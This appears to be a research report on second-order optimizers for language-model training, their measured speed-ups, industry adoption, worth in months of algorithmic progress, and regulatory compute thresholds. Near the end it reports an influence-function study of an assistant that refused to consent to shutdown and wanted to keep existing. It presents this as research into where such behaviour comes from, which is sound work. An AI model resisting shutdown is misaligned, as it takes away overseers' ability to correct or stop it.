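SOAP, Shampoo and Muon all use rough approximations of curvature. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) estimated how much performance is lost to these approximations by building an optimizer that uses the full Gauss-Newton matrix, including curvature that links different layers. They tested it on a 150-million-parameter model.

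At each step, the optimizer builds the same kind of quadratic model of the loss as in the Harvard tests, without storing the matrix, and runs many small Muon updates to get close to its minimum. It then tries moves of different lengths towards that point on the real network and keeps the best one.

With batches so large that further increases no longer helped, full Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP took 292 steps, 5.4 times as many as Gauss-Newton, and Muon took about 16 times as many. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers took 78 steps, so SOAP needed 3.7 times as many. Using the exact loss instead of a quadratic approximation made little difference. A better approximation of each layer's own curvature could therefore capture most of the possible gain. In *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What’s Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*,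 Kakade described the method as an "oracle" for studying how much performance current optimizers miss.

The factor of 5.4 applies only to the number of steps, and a developer could not obtain that saving today. Each step used 240 million tokens and contained about 1,800 small Muon updates, which had to run one after another. The 54 steps therefore included nearly 100,000 sequential updates and used about 13 billion tokens, over four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The team's code was also about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

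With a fixed budget of 3 billion tokens, full Gauss-Newton beat SOAP only at batch sizes above about 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in about 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. Better use of curvature thus seems to save a lot of serial time for developers with enough chips to run very large batches, but little data at ordinary batch sizes.

### Results by kind of speed-up

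A factor of 1.4 in the table means the comparison method needed 1.4 times as many tokens, steps or operations. The last four rows compare losses after equal training, and these losses do not convert directly into a factor.

| Measure | Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Wen and colleagues | Matrix-based against AdamW, 130 million parameters | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Tokens | Wen and colleagues | Matrix-based against AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters | About 1.1 |
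| Compute, without the optimizer's own | Qiu and colleagues | Muon, SOAP and Shampoo against AdamW, 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.4 |
| Steps | Khona and colleagues | Muon with doubled batch against AdamW, 72 billion parameters | About 2, at lower loss |
| Steps | Abreu and colleagues | Full Gauss-Newton against SOAP, 150 million parameters | 5.4, with very costly steps |
| Clock time | Ghita and Desai | SOAP against AdamW in distillation | 2 to 4 times slower |
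| Loss | Semenov and colleagues | SOAP against AdamW, 720 million parameters | Better in short runs, worse in long ones |
| Loss | Lu and colleagues | SOAP against AdamW, 10.6 million parameters | No clear difference |
| Loss | Khona and colleagues | KL-SOAP against Muon, 30 billion parameters | Slightly better |
| Loss | Dang and colleagues | SOAP against Muon and Shampoo, small model | Best up to 1 million tokens per batch, behind both at 2 million |

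## Have frontier developers used the Harvard results, and would others have found them anyway?

NVIDIA, Meta and researchers at Apple have used Harvard results, but the documented uses are in research and software libraries. The developers of Kimi K2, Arcee Trinity Large and MAI-Thinking-1 have reported training those models with Muon or AdamW. The leading closed developers rarely publish their optimizers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses Harvard's SOAP. Without Harvard's work, developers would probably still have most of today's gain from matrix-based optimizers, because Muon appeared within three weeks of SOAP and uses fewer computing resources.

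### Documented use

NVIDIA has made the most direct use of SOAP. In the documentation for its open library Emerging-Optimizers, *emerging_optimizers.soap*, it describes its code as a variant of SOAP and links to the Harvard paper. One setting switches off a correction to the running averages $L$ and $R$ that the original code lacks, so that NVIDIA's engineers can test their version against the original. Khona and colleagues also used the Harvard code as the reference version when they traced its instability with large batches, and they released their improved version in the same library.

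NVIDIA still treats SOAP as experimental. Its *Emerging Optimizers Documentation* describes the library, which includes SOAP, as a research project whose interfaces may change. A later version of the library puts this SOAP code under *legacy_soap* and turns on the KL-Shampoo estimates by default. NVIDIA's guide to training large models with newer optimizers focuses on Muon and lists an improved SOAP among the options for researchers. Khona and colleagues wrote that developers could not get SOAP's full benefit on frontier models until it had better support for tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer among several chips.

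Meta has its own version of SOAP. In their distillation tests, Ghita and Desai compared its default configuration with a version they had adapted from the Harvard code. Meta's version divides each layer into blocks at most 1,024 wide and spreads the optimizer's work over many chips, while the adapted version treated each layer as a whole. Training with Meta's version was 1.6 to 1.9 times faster in clock time, though the student models matched their teacher slightly less well. Meta's engineers have evidently worked to make SOAP practical, but a configuration in a software library is not evidence that Meta trains its main models with it.

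Researchers at Apple used the Harvard batch-size law to plan a large experiment. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of choosing pretraining documents, using over 500 models trained on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Batches above the critical size would have made some models look worse for reasons unrelated to their data. The researchers therefore calculated the critical size for each amount of data from the formula of Zhang and colleagues, subtracted 20% as a safety margin, and rounded down to a power of two. For 152 billion tokens, this gives batches of about 2.1 million tokens. Because the formula depends only on the amount of data, they needed at most eight batch sizes for the 53 combinations of model size and data amount they trained on each dataset.

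Other researchers have also built on CompleteP, the set of transfer rules that Dey and colleagues developed at Harvard, Cerebras and elsewhere. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2026) extended it to batch size, training length and all of the optimizer's settings in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*. They found that the best settings for a short run need further correction before they suit a longer one.

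### Optimizers in released models

Muon's use in released models is much better documented. According to NVIDIA, the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were trained with it. Muon is closely related to Shampoo and SOAP, but Keller Jordan and colleagues developed it, not the Harvard group.

In a third example, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. They trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using Muon for the hidden layers and AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer. They say they prefer Muon to AdamW because it has a higher critical batch size and uses data better. After 4.9 trillion tokens, they increased the batch size from about 101 million to 134 million tokens. They also adjusted Muon's learning rate to the shape of each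 layer, and found that the best rate then carried over between model widths.

The Harvard group has studied all of these subjects, but Sirovatka and colleagues took their methods from elsewhere. They credit Muon and the learning-rate rule to Jordan and colleagues, and the batch increase to the Chinese company MiniMax. They also set the initial scale of each block's output in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, while CompleteP uses 1/L.

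Other developers have stayed with AdamW. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes training a model with 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens. The company used AdamW with a cosine schedule and kept the batch at 134 million tokens throughout, whereas Seesaw would have enlarged the batch as the learning rate fell.

The Harvard law, in the form the Apple researchers used, gives a critical batch size of only about 49 million tokens for a run this long, though this extrapolates far beyond the original measurements. The law may set too low a limit for mixture-of-experts models. Microsoft's model sends each token to 8 of 512 experts, so an average expert receives only about 2 million tokens per batch. Or Microsoft may have accepted some wasted data in return for fewer steps.

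Microsoft AI also explains how it decides whether to adopt a new method. It trains models of increasing size with the old and new methods, starting at 365 million active parameters, and calculates how many times as much compute or time the old method would need to reach the same loss. The company usually compares compute, but it compares clock time when it wants to know how well a design suits its hardware. One alternative arrangement of the mixture-of-experts layers scored 1.03 on compute, a slight improvement, but only 0.82 on time, and Microsoft kept its existing arrangement.

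SOAP could fail a test like this. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares optimizers on three sizes of language model, using one machine with eight H100 chips. SOAP had the lowest loss at every size. But on the largest model, it took 2.15 times as long as AdamW to reach AdamW's final loss, because the time to compute eigenvectors grows with the cube of a layer's width. The original SOAP code avoids much of this work, and it saved clock time in the Harvard tests. A variant of SOAP in the same study that needs less computation ended within 0.008 of SOAP's loss and took the same time as AdamW to reach AdamW's loss on the largest model.

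Muon adds much less computation than SOAP. In NVIDIA's measurements, switching from AdamW to Muon reduced training throughput by about 2% on Kimi K2 and 4% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Developers probably chose Muon over SOAP mainly because it needs less computation and memory.

### Before SOAP, and behind closed doors

Companies were interested in this family of optimizers before the Harvard group published SOAP. In 2024, Shampoo beat every other entry in AlgoPerf, a contest that measures how quickly training algorithms reach fixed targets. Google had also gone beyond AdamW, reporting that it used higher-order preconditioning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash. That term covers Shampoo, K-FAC and similar methods, so it does not show which one Google used.

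Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely say how they optimize their largest models. One of them could be using SOAP, or could have a private optimizer that makes SOAP irrelevant. Open developers' choices are a poor guide to what closed developers use, because a closed developer with a larger budget can afford to write and tune software that a smaller company would avoid. Citations are also an imperfect record, because a company could take an idea from a later paper that built on the Harvard work and cite only that paper.

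People can also bring methods into a company without any published record. Josh Gardner, a co-author of the Apple paper that used the batch-size law, has since moved to Anthropic, according to a note in the paper, but this does not show whether Anthropic uses the law. The Harvard researchers' best-documented links to industry are joint projects, such as the work with Amazon and Cerebras staff.

### Would others have found SOAP?

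The timing of Muon, another optimizer, is the best evidence of how much difference SOAP made compared with what others would have found without it. The SOAP paper appeared in September 2024. By October 5, less than three weeks later, Jordan had posted improved settings for an early version of Muon in Modded-NanoGPT, a public project for training a small language model quickly. Nikhil Vyas, SOAP's lead author, then copied the project to compare the two optimizers in *Modded-NanoGPT (SOAP optimizer experiments)*.

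Jordan could have read the SOAP paper, but three weeks was little time to develop Muon from it. The mathematics behind Muon is also older than SOAP. Khona and colleagues trace its type of update, spectral descent, to papers from 2015. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, published a study of Muon on larger language models in February 2025, only about four months after Jordan's posts.

Many other groups were working on related problems. Khona and colleagues list ten variants of Muon, all published between July 2025 and April 2026, and several variants of Shampoo besides SOAP. In February 2026, two other teams published software that divides the work of such optimizers among many chips.

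Some of the Harvard discoveries overlapped even more closely with other people's work. In *Improving SOAP Using Iterative Whitening and Muon*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for $L$ and $R$ with the same form as KL-Shampoo, which NVIDIA later used to stabilize SOAP. They acknowledged that Lin and colleagues had already obtained the same solution in a 2024 paper. The Harvard team also noticed that refreshing SOAP's axes more often early in training made it more stable, and credited the developer Lucas Nestler with the same observation. NVIDIA later needed more frequent refreshes to keep SOAP stable too.

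The strongest evidence that others would not have found these results as soon is that more than three years passed between Google's disappointing trial of a method nearly identical to SOAP and the Harvard tests that showed the method worked. Interest in Shampoo was growing after AlgoPerf, so without Harvard someone else would probably have tried again in less than another three years, but a delay of a year or more is plausible.

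Such a delay would matter only to the extent that SOAP does something Muon cannot. In a simple simulation, Vyas and colleagues generated random gradients in which some columns were 100 times as large as others. Muon evened out the columns almost perfectly when the matrix was square. When one side was four times as long as the other, as in many transformer layers, the large columns remained 3.4 times as large as the others, and when it was 50 times as long, they remained 14 times as large. SOAP can handle all of these cases.

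The team therefore combined the two, using SOAP on the shorter side of each layer and then applying Muon. In a setup based on the original 360-million-parameter SOAP experiments, the combination ended with a loss about 0.03 lower than Muon's, even though the researchers tried 79 settings for Muon and only 3 for the combination. In Modded-NanoGPT, the difference was only about 0.005 at the usual batch size of about 500,000 tokens. The researchers called these experiments preliminary. Together with KL-SOAP's slight lead in NVIDIA's tests, the experiments suggest that adding SOAP to Muon helps, but much less than replacing AdamW with either one.

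### The other Harvard results

The batch-size law also had predecessors. OpenAI researchers had already expressed the critical batch size as a power law in the loss. In January 2024, nine months before the Harvard paper, DeepSeek published a formula for the optimal batch size in tokens, which *Power Lines* (2025) gives as

$$B_{\text{opt}} = 0.292\,C^{0.327}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, which is proportional to model size times data, so doubling either one raises the formula's batch size by 25%. The Harvard experiments found that the critical batch size depends almost entirely on the data. The distinction matters to a developer who trains a small model on a very large amount of data, because a formula based on compute gives the same batch size for that run as for a large model trained on less data with the same compute.

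Others would probably have made the same distinction within a year. Merrill and colleagues, who also found that model size has little effect on the critical batch size, published in May 2025, seven months after the Harvard paper. *Power Lines*, which also fits laws for the critical batch size, came out the same month. Both teams knew of the Harvard result, so their timing is only a rough guide to what they would have done without it. Schaipp's partial confirmation followed in July 2026.

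Seesaw has probably made less difference to practice so far, since developers were already enlarging batches during training. Khona and colleagues took their schedule from a January 2025 paper by MiniMax, which used the loss to set the batch size. They started at 2 million tokens and doubled the batch repeatedly early in training, raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Seesaw applies later in a run, when the learning rate falls. On batch size, Khona and colleagues cite OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but not Seesaw or the Harvard law. They do cite the Harvard work on Shampoo and SOAP.

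CompleteP is the result that others were least likely to reach soon. Greg Yang and colleagues had advised using 1/√L, so a team that trusted them had little reason to test CompleteP's 1/L. Harvard can claim only part of the credit because it shared the work with Cerebras. The practical effect is also uncertain, since developers such as Arcee still use 1/√L.

### The case for a larger effect

A result can speed up the field even if someone else would have found it later. Clear theory and open code save later researchers time, and work on SOAP provides several examples. Khona and colleagues could look for the cause of SOAP's instability because they had working code. Ghita and Desai confirmed that their adaptation of SOAP was correct by giving it and the original the same gradients. The one-sided variant and Meta's blockwise version both address SOAP's main weakness, its computational overhead,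 so developers may have more reason to adopt SOAP in future.

Smaller developers probably benefit most, because they depend more on published results than a company that can afford to train hundreds of test models to find a good batch size or optimizer. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues had limited time and compute, and built Trinity Large using a published optimizer, a published learning-rate rule and a modified copy of someone else's open code. The optimizer was Muon, so their work isn't evidence of Harvard's influence, but a small developer could adopt SOAP in the same way.

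Publication may therefore help other developers catch up more than it advances the frontier. If a leading company already had an equally good private optimizer in 2024, SOAP helped it very little. If it was still using AdamW, SOAP and Muon both gave it a reason to switch at about the same time, so without SOAP it would probably have switched months later at most.

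## How much AI progress is a faster optimizer worth?

An optimizer that cuts training compute by a factor of 1.4 is worth about 2.3 months of algorithmic progress at the rate of recent years. A factor of 1.1 is worth about 19 days. The gains in independent tests of SOAP, Muon and Shampoo against well-tuned AdamW were mostly between these two factors. A developer gets the gain only once, when it switches to the new optimizer, and Harvard's work accounts for only part of it.

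### Efficiency gains of about sixfold a year

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this by plotting ability against compute; the curve shifts left when someone finds a better method.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the curve moves. No single benchmark covers enough years, because models soon score close to 100% on it. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and fitted

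$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related ability to the training compute $F$:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. To keep the two apart, they estimated $k$ from models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. Only three generations of Meta's Llama offered enough data, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of

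$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Twelve models are a small sample for estimating $k$. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of fourfold a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone give twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

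Other estimates differ as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study also led by Ho, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That analysis includes training after pretraining and tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

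The rate may also have risen since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines losses that OpenAI published for its own models, which have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could explain some of this, and the models' scores on combined benchmarks have not sped up as much.

Jared Kaplan, a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on batch size, is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Ho and colleagues found a smaller lead for algorithms. In their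 central estimates, the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, and better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 of those units with no growth in compute.

### From a speed-up to months

If the compute needed falls sixfold every 12 months, it falls by a factor $s$ in $t$ months, where $6^{t/12} = s$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{12\,\ln s}{\ln 6}$$

The result depends on the assumed rate. When the whole field moves faster, the same speed-up is worth less time.

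| Assumed rate per year | Source | Speed-up of 1.4 | Speed-up of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.7 months | 32 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 2.3 months | 19 days |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, second measure | 1.8 months | 16 days |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.5 months | 13 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.0 month | 8 days |

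A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits Muon alone with a compute saving of about a factor of 2. That would equal 4.6 months of progress at the sixfold rate, but the independent tests found no saving that large over well-tuned AdamW.

These are months of algorithmic progress alone. The frontier also advances because developers use more compute, so a speed-up is worth fewer months of total progress. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a 1.4-fold speed-up adds $0.168 \times \ln 1.4$, or about 0.057 units of ability. That is a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the frontier advances that much in about five weeks.

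The speed-ups also apply only to pretraining, while the benchmark scores reflect later training too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks. A better pretraining optimizer would not have produced those gains. If pretraining takes half of a model's training compute and the new optimizer doesn't help with the other half, a speed-up of 1.4 in pretraining becomes 1.17 overall, which is worth about one month of AI progress instead of 2.3.

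The conversion covers the whole family of matrix-based optimizers. Most of the gain that developers have adopted comes from Muon, which was not developed at Harvard. For a developer who would have had Muon anyway, SOAP adds only its small advantage over Muon, minus the extra arithmetic it requires.

Switching from AdamW also moves a developer ahead only once, by 2.3 months, after which progress continues at the old rate. To sustain a sixfold yearly gain from 1.4-fold improvements alone, researchers would need more than five independent ones every year.

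### Where the gains came from

The 2024 study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of that gain came from each invention. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

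Most changes gave gains of less than a factor of 2. Normalization and the choice of optimizer helped more than activation functions or the encoding of word positions, but still by less than a factor of 2. Common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Together, the changes gave a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate factors.

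Most of the progress the team could explain came from two larger changes. One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the team explained a total factor of 3,360, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

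Optimizers therefore seem to be a minor source of the estimated 22,000-fold gain. On the same logarithmic scale, even a factor of 2 would account for only 7% of it. But the period ends before SOAP and Muon appeared, and the optimizer comparison was between Adam and SGD.

The two large changes also mattered more in bigger runs. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But Adam's advantage over SGD stayed about the same as models grew. All of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large runs extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested. The 2024 study had reached the opposite conclusion, that gains that grow with scale appeared negligible, from a statistical fit to published models. The new experiments are better evidence because they compare methods directly and hold other conditions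 fixed.

If some gains grow with scale, part of the measured yearly progress depends on compute growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case where a better algorithm brings no benefit until developers have enough compute to exploit it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a milder example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the next with three times as many. Its old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the old model's scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

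Davidson expects this bias to be small when a company compares successive models, because compute grows only a little between them. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for the bias and assumed that gains are the same at every scale. If their sixfold rate is too high for a developer with fixed compute, an optimizer is worth more months of progress to that developer than the formula gives.

It is still unclear whether the advantage of matrix-based optimizers changes with scale, because tests by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues gave conflicting results.

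### What the conversion leaves out

The formula includes the number of operations but not serial time. Seesaw uses as many operations as a standard schedule, so $s$ is 1 and its value under the formula is zero. Yet a developer with enough chips could use it to shorten a six-month run to less than four months and release the model about two months earlier. In calendar time, this is worth as much as a 1.4-fold saving in compute.

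Shorter serial time can also make a run worth starting. If methods become six times more efficient each year, those chosen at the start of an eight-month run are 3.3 times less efficient than the newest ones by the time it ends. For a four-month run, the factor is 1.8. A developer might reject the eight-month run for that reason, but accept it if an optimizer that needs half as many updates could shorten it to four months. Muon needed half as many updates with doubled batches in NVIDIA's largest test.

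Faster training also speeds up research, because researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If every experiment needed 1.4 times less compute, progress would be $1.4^{0.45} \approx 1.16$ times as fast. Over a year, this would add nearly two months of progress. The true effect is probably smaller, since many experiments concern later stages of training, where the optimizer may not help. The speedup also counts only until the field would have found an equally good optimizer anyway. If that would have taken three months, the gain is about two weeks of progress.

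### Laws that count training operations

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk.

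As training becomes more efficient, models of the same ability drop below these thresholds. A model that takes 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train with AdamW would take 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> with an optimizer that is 1.4 times as efficient. To keep covering the same models, a legislature would have to lower a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

An optimizer alone makes this difference only for models slightly above the threshold. Algorithmic progress overall has a much larger effect. At sixfold a year, an ability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations will take 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months, or after only 7 to 10 months at MIRI's rates. MIRI's rates may be the better guide here, because they measure how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing model.

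Kaplan's figures suggest that the thresholds already miss some frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers. At the sixfold rate, lowering the threshold to that level would offset about 15 months of progress.

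International agreements that rely on monitoring compute face a similar problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points to a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithms and inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model takes less compute than the plan assumes, smaller, unwatched clusters could be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the largest may well have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. How much the news matters therefore depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which outsiders can only guess.

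Limits on large training runs also do little to slow the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that half of the innovations it catalogs would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. The models in the original SOAP experiments were small by frontier standards too.

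A limit based on loss would capture the gains from a better optimizer, because a lower loss brings a model closer to the limit however little compute it took. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objected that such a limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning and would be easy to evade. For instance, a developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining.

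## What does this research explain that safety work can use?

Safety researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data with nearly the same mathematics as SOAP, but they took it from earlier work, not Harvard's. Experiments on small models suggest that the choice of optimizer also affects what a model learns, though they did not measure safety-relevant behavior such as refusals. A team from Harvard and Stanford showed that pretraining compute predicts the best attainable scores on several benchmarks, but not on mathematics, where those scores kept rising.

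### Tracing an answer to its training data

Suppose a chatbot outputs a request not to be shut down. The request may imitate science fiction in the training data, or it may have a more worrying cause. Finding the training documents that made it more likely would help to distinguish these explanations. Retraining the model with and without each document would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate each document's effect without retraining.

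The estimate treats the loss around the trained weights as a bowl. If the weights $\theta$ minimize the average loss over $N$ documents, the gradient there is zero. Adding one document with loss $\ell$ tilts the bowl slightly, and the minimum moves by $\Delta\theta$ to the point where the gradient is zero again:

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta = -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell$$

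Here $H$ is the Hessian. If $f$ is the log-probability of the chatbot's answer, it changes by

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f^\top\Delta\theta = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell$$

A positive result means the document made the answer more likely. The Hessian matters because moving the weights raises the loss on the other documents faster in some directions than in others. If a new document's gradient is equally large along an axis with curvature 1 and an axis with curvature 0.01, the weights move 100 times as far along the flatter one.

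Real networks don't meet the assumptions behind this formula. Training usually stops before the weights reach a minimum, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The formula then estimates a more limited change, in which training lowers the loss on the new document while keeping the model's weights and outputs close to what they were.

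For a language model, $G$ is too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers had used an iterative method that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the largest network they had studied this way had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters by using E-KFAC (also written EK-FAC), an ancestor of SOAP that corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues.

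For each layer, K-FAC records how the layer's inputs vary together, in a matrix $A$, and how the gradients at its outputs vary together, in a matrix $S$. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of the two matrices, and let $\Lambda_{ij}$ be the measured average square of the gradient along each pair of eigenvectors. If $F$ is the gradient of $f$ for this layer, written as a matrix, the calculation is

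$$F' = Q_S^\top F\,Q_A \qquad\qquad N'_{ij} = \frac{F'_{ij}}{\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda} \qquad\qquad N = Q_S\,N'\,Q_A^\top$$

SOAP's update also rotates, divides and rotates back, but it divides by the square root of the average squares, while this calculation divides by the averages themselves, plus $\lambda$. The researchers needed to do this calculation only once per answer. They could then compare $N$ with the gradient of each candidate document by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. E-KFAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

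### What influence functions found

In one test, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. They included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and one about a coalition government in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

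Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behavior in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was spread over many documents, so typical answers did not come from memorizing a handful of them. Larger models generalized more abstractly, including across languages. But a document had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question.

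The most serious objection is that the formula describes a small hypothetical change near the finished weights, and earlier studies had found that its predictions matched actual retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues checked E-KFAC against the hypothetical change but did not establish how well that change represents real training. They expected the method to miss larger developments, such as the formation of new circuits. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed influences on pretrained models. If fine-tuning had taught the assistant to plan for its own survival, this test could have missed it. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

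### Separating memorization from reasoning

K-FAC has a second use in safety research. Language models can recite long passages from their training data, which raises privacy and copyright problems. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used K-FAC to find the parts of a model's weights that support this recitation (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

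Earlier research had linked memorized examples to high curvature, since a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many documents, which reverses the pattern. If one direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for one document in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every document has an average 100 times higher. Directions that many documents share therefore have higher average curvature than directions used for only a few memorized passages.

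To remove recitation, the researchers rotated a layer's weight matrix onto the K-FAC eigenvectors and kept the highest-curvature entries that together made up 60% of the total curvature. They then set the other entries to zero and rotated the matrix back, editing three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B this way. They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, which learns from a list of memorized passages which weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that removes a weight matrix's smallest singular values without using curvature.

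| Method | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet learned from training passages like those in the first column, and it worked much less well on the quotes. The K-FAC edit suppressed both, but it also damaged the model, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this rise adds 0.18 to the loss, about six times the reduction the Harvard team got by adding SOAP to Muon.

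The edit damaged some abilities more than others. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions that required remembered facts, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among remembered facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives and hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact.

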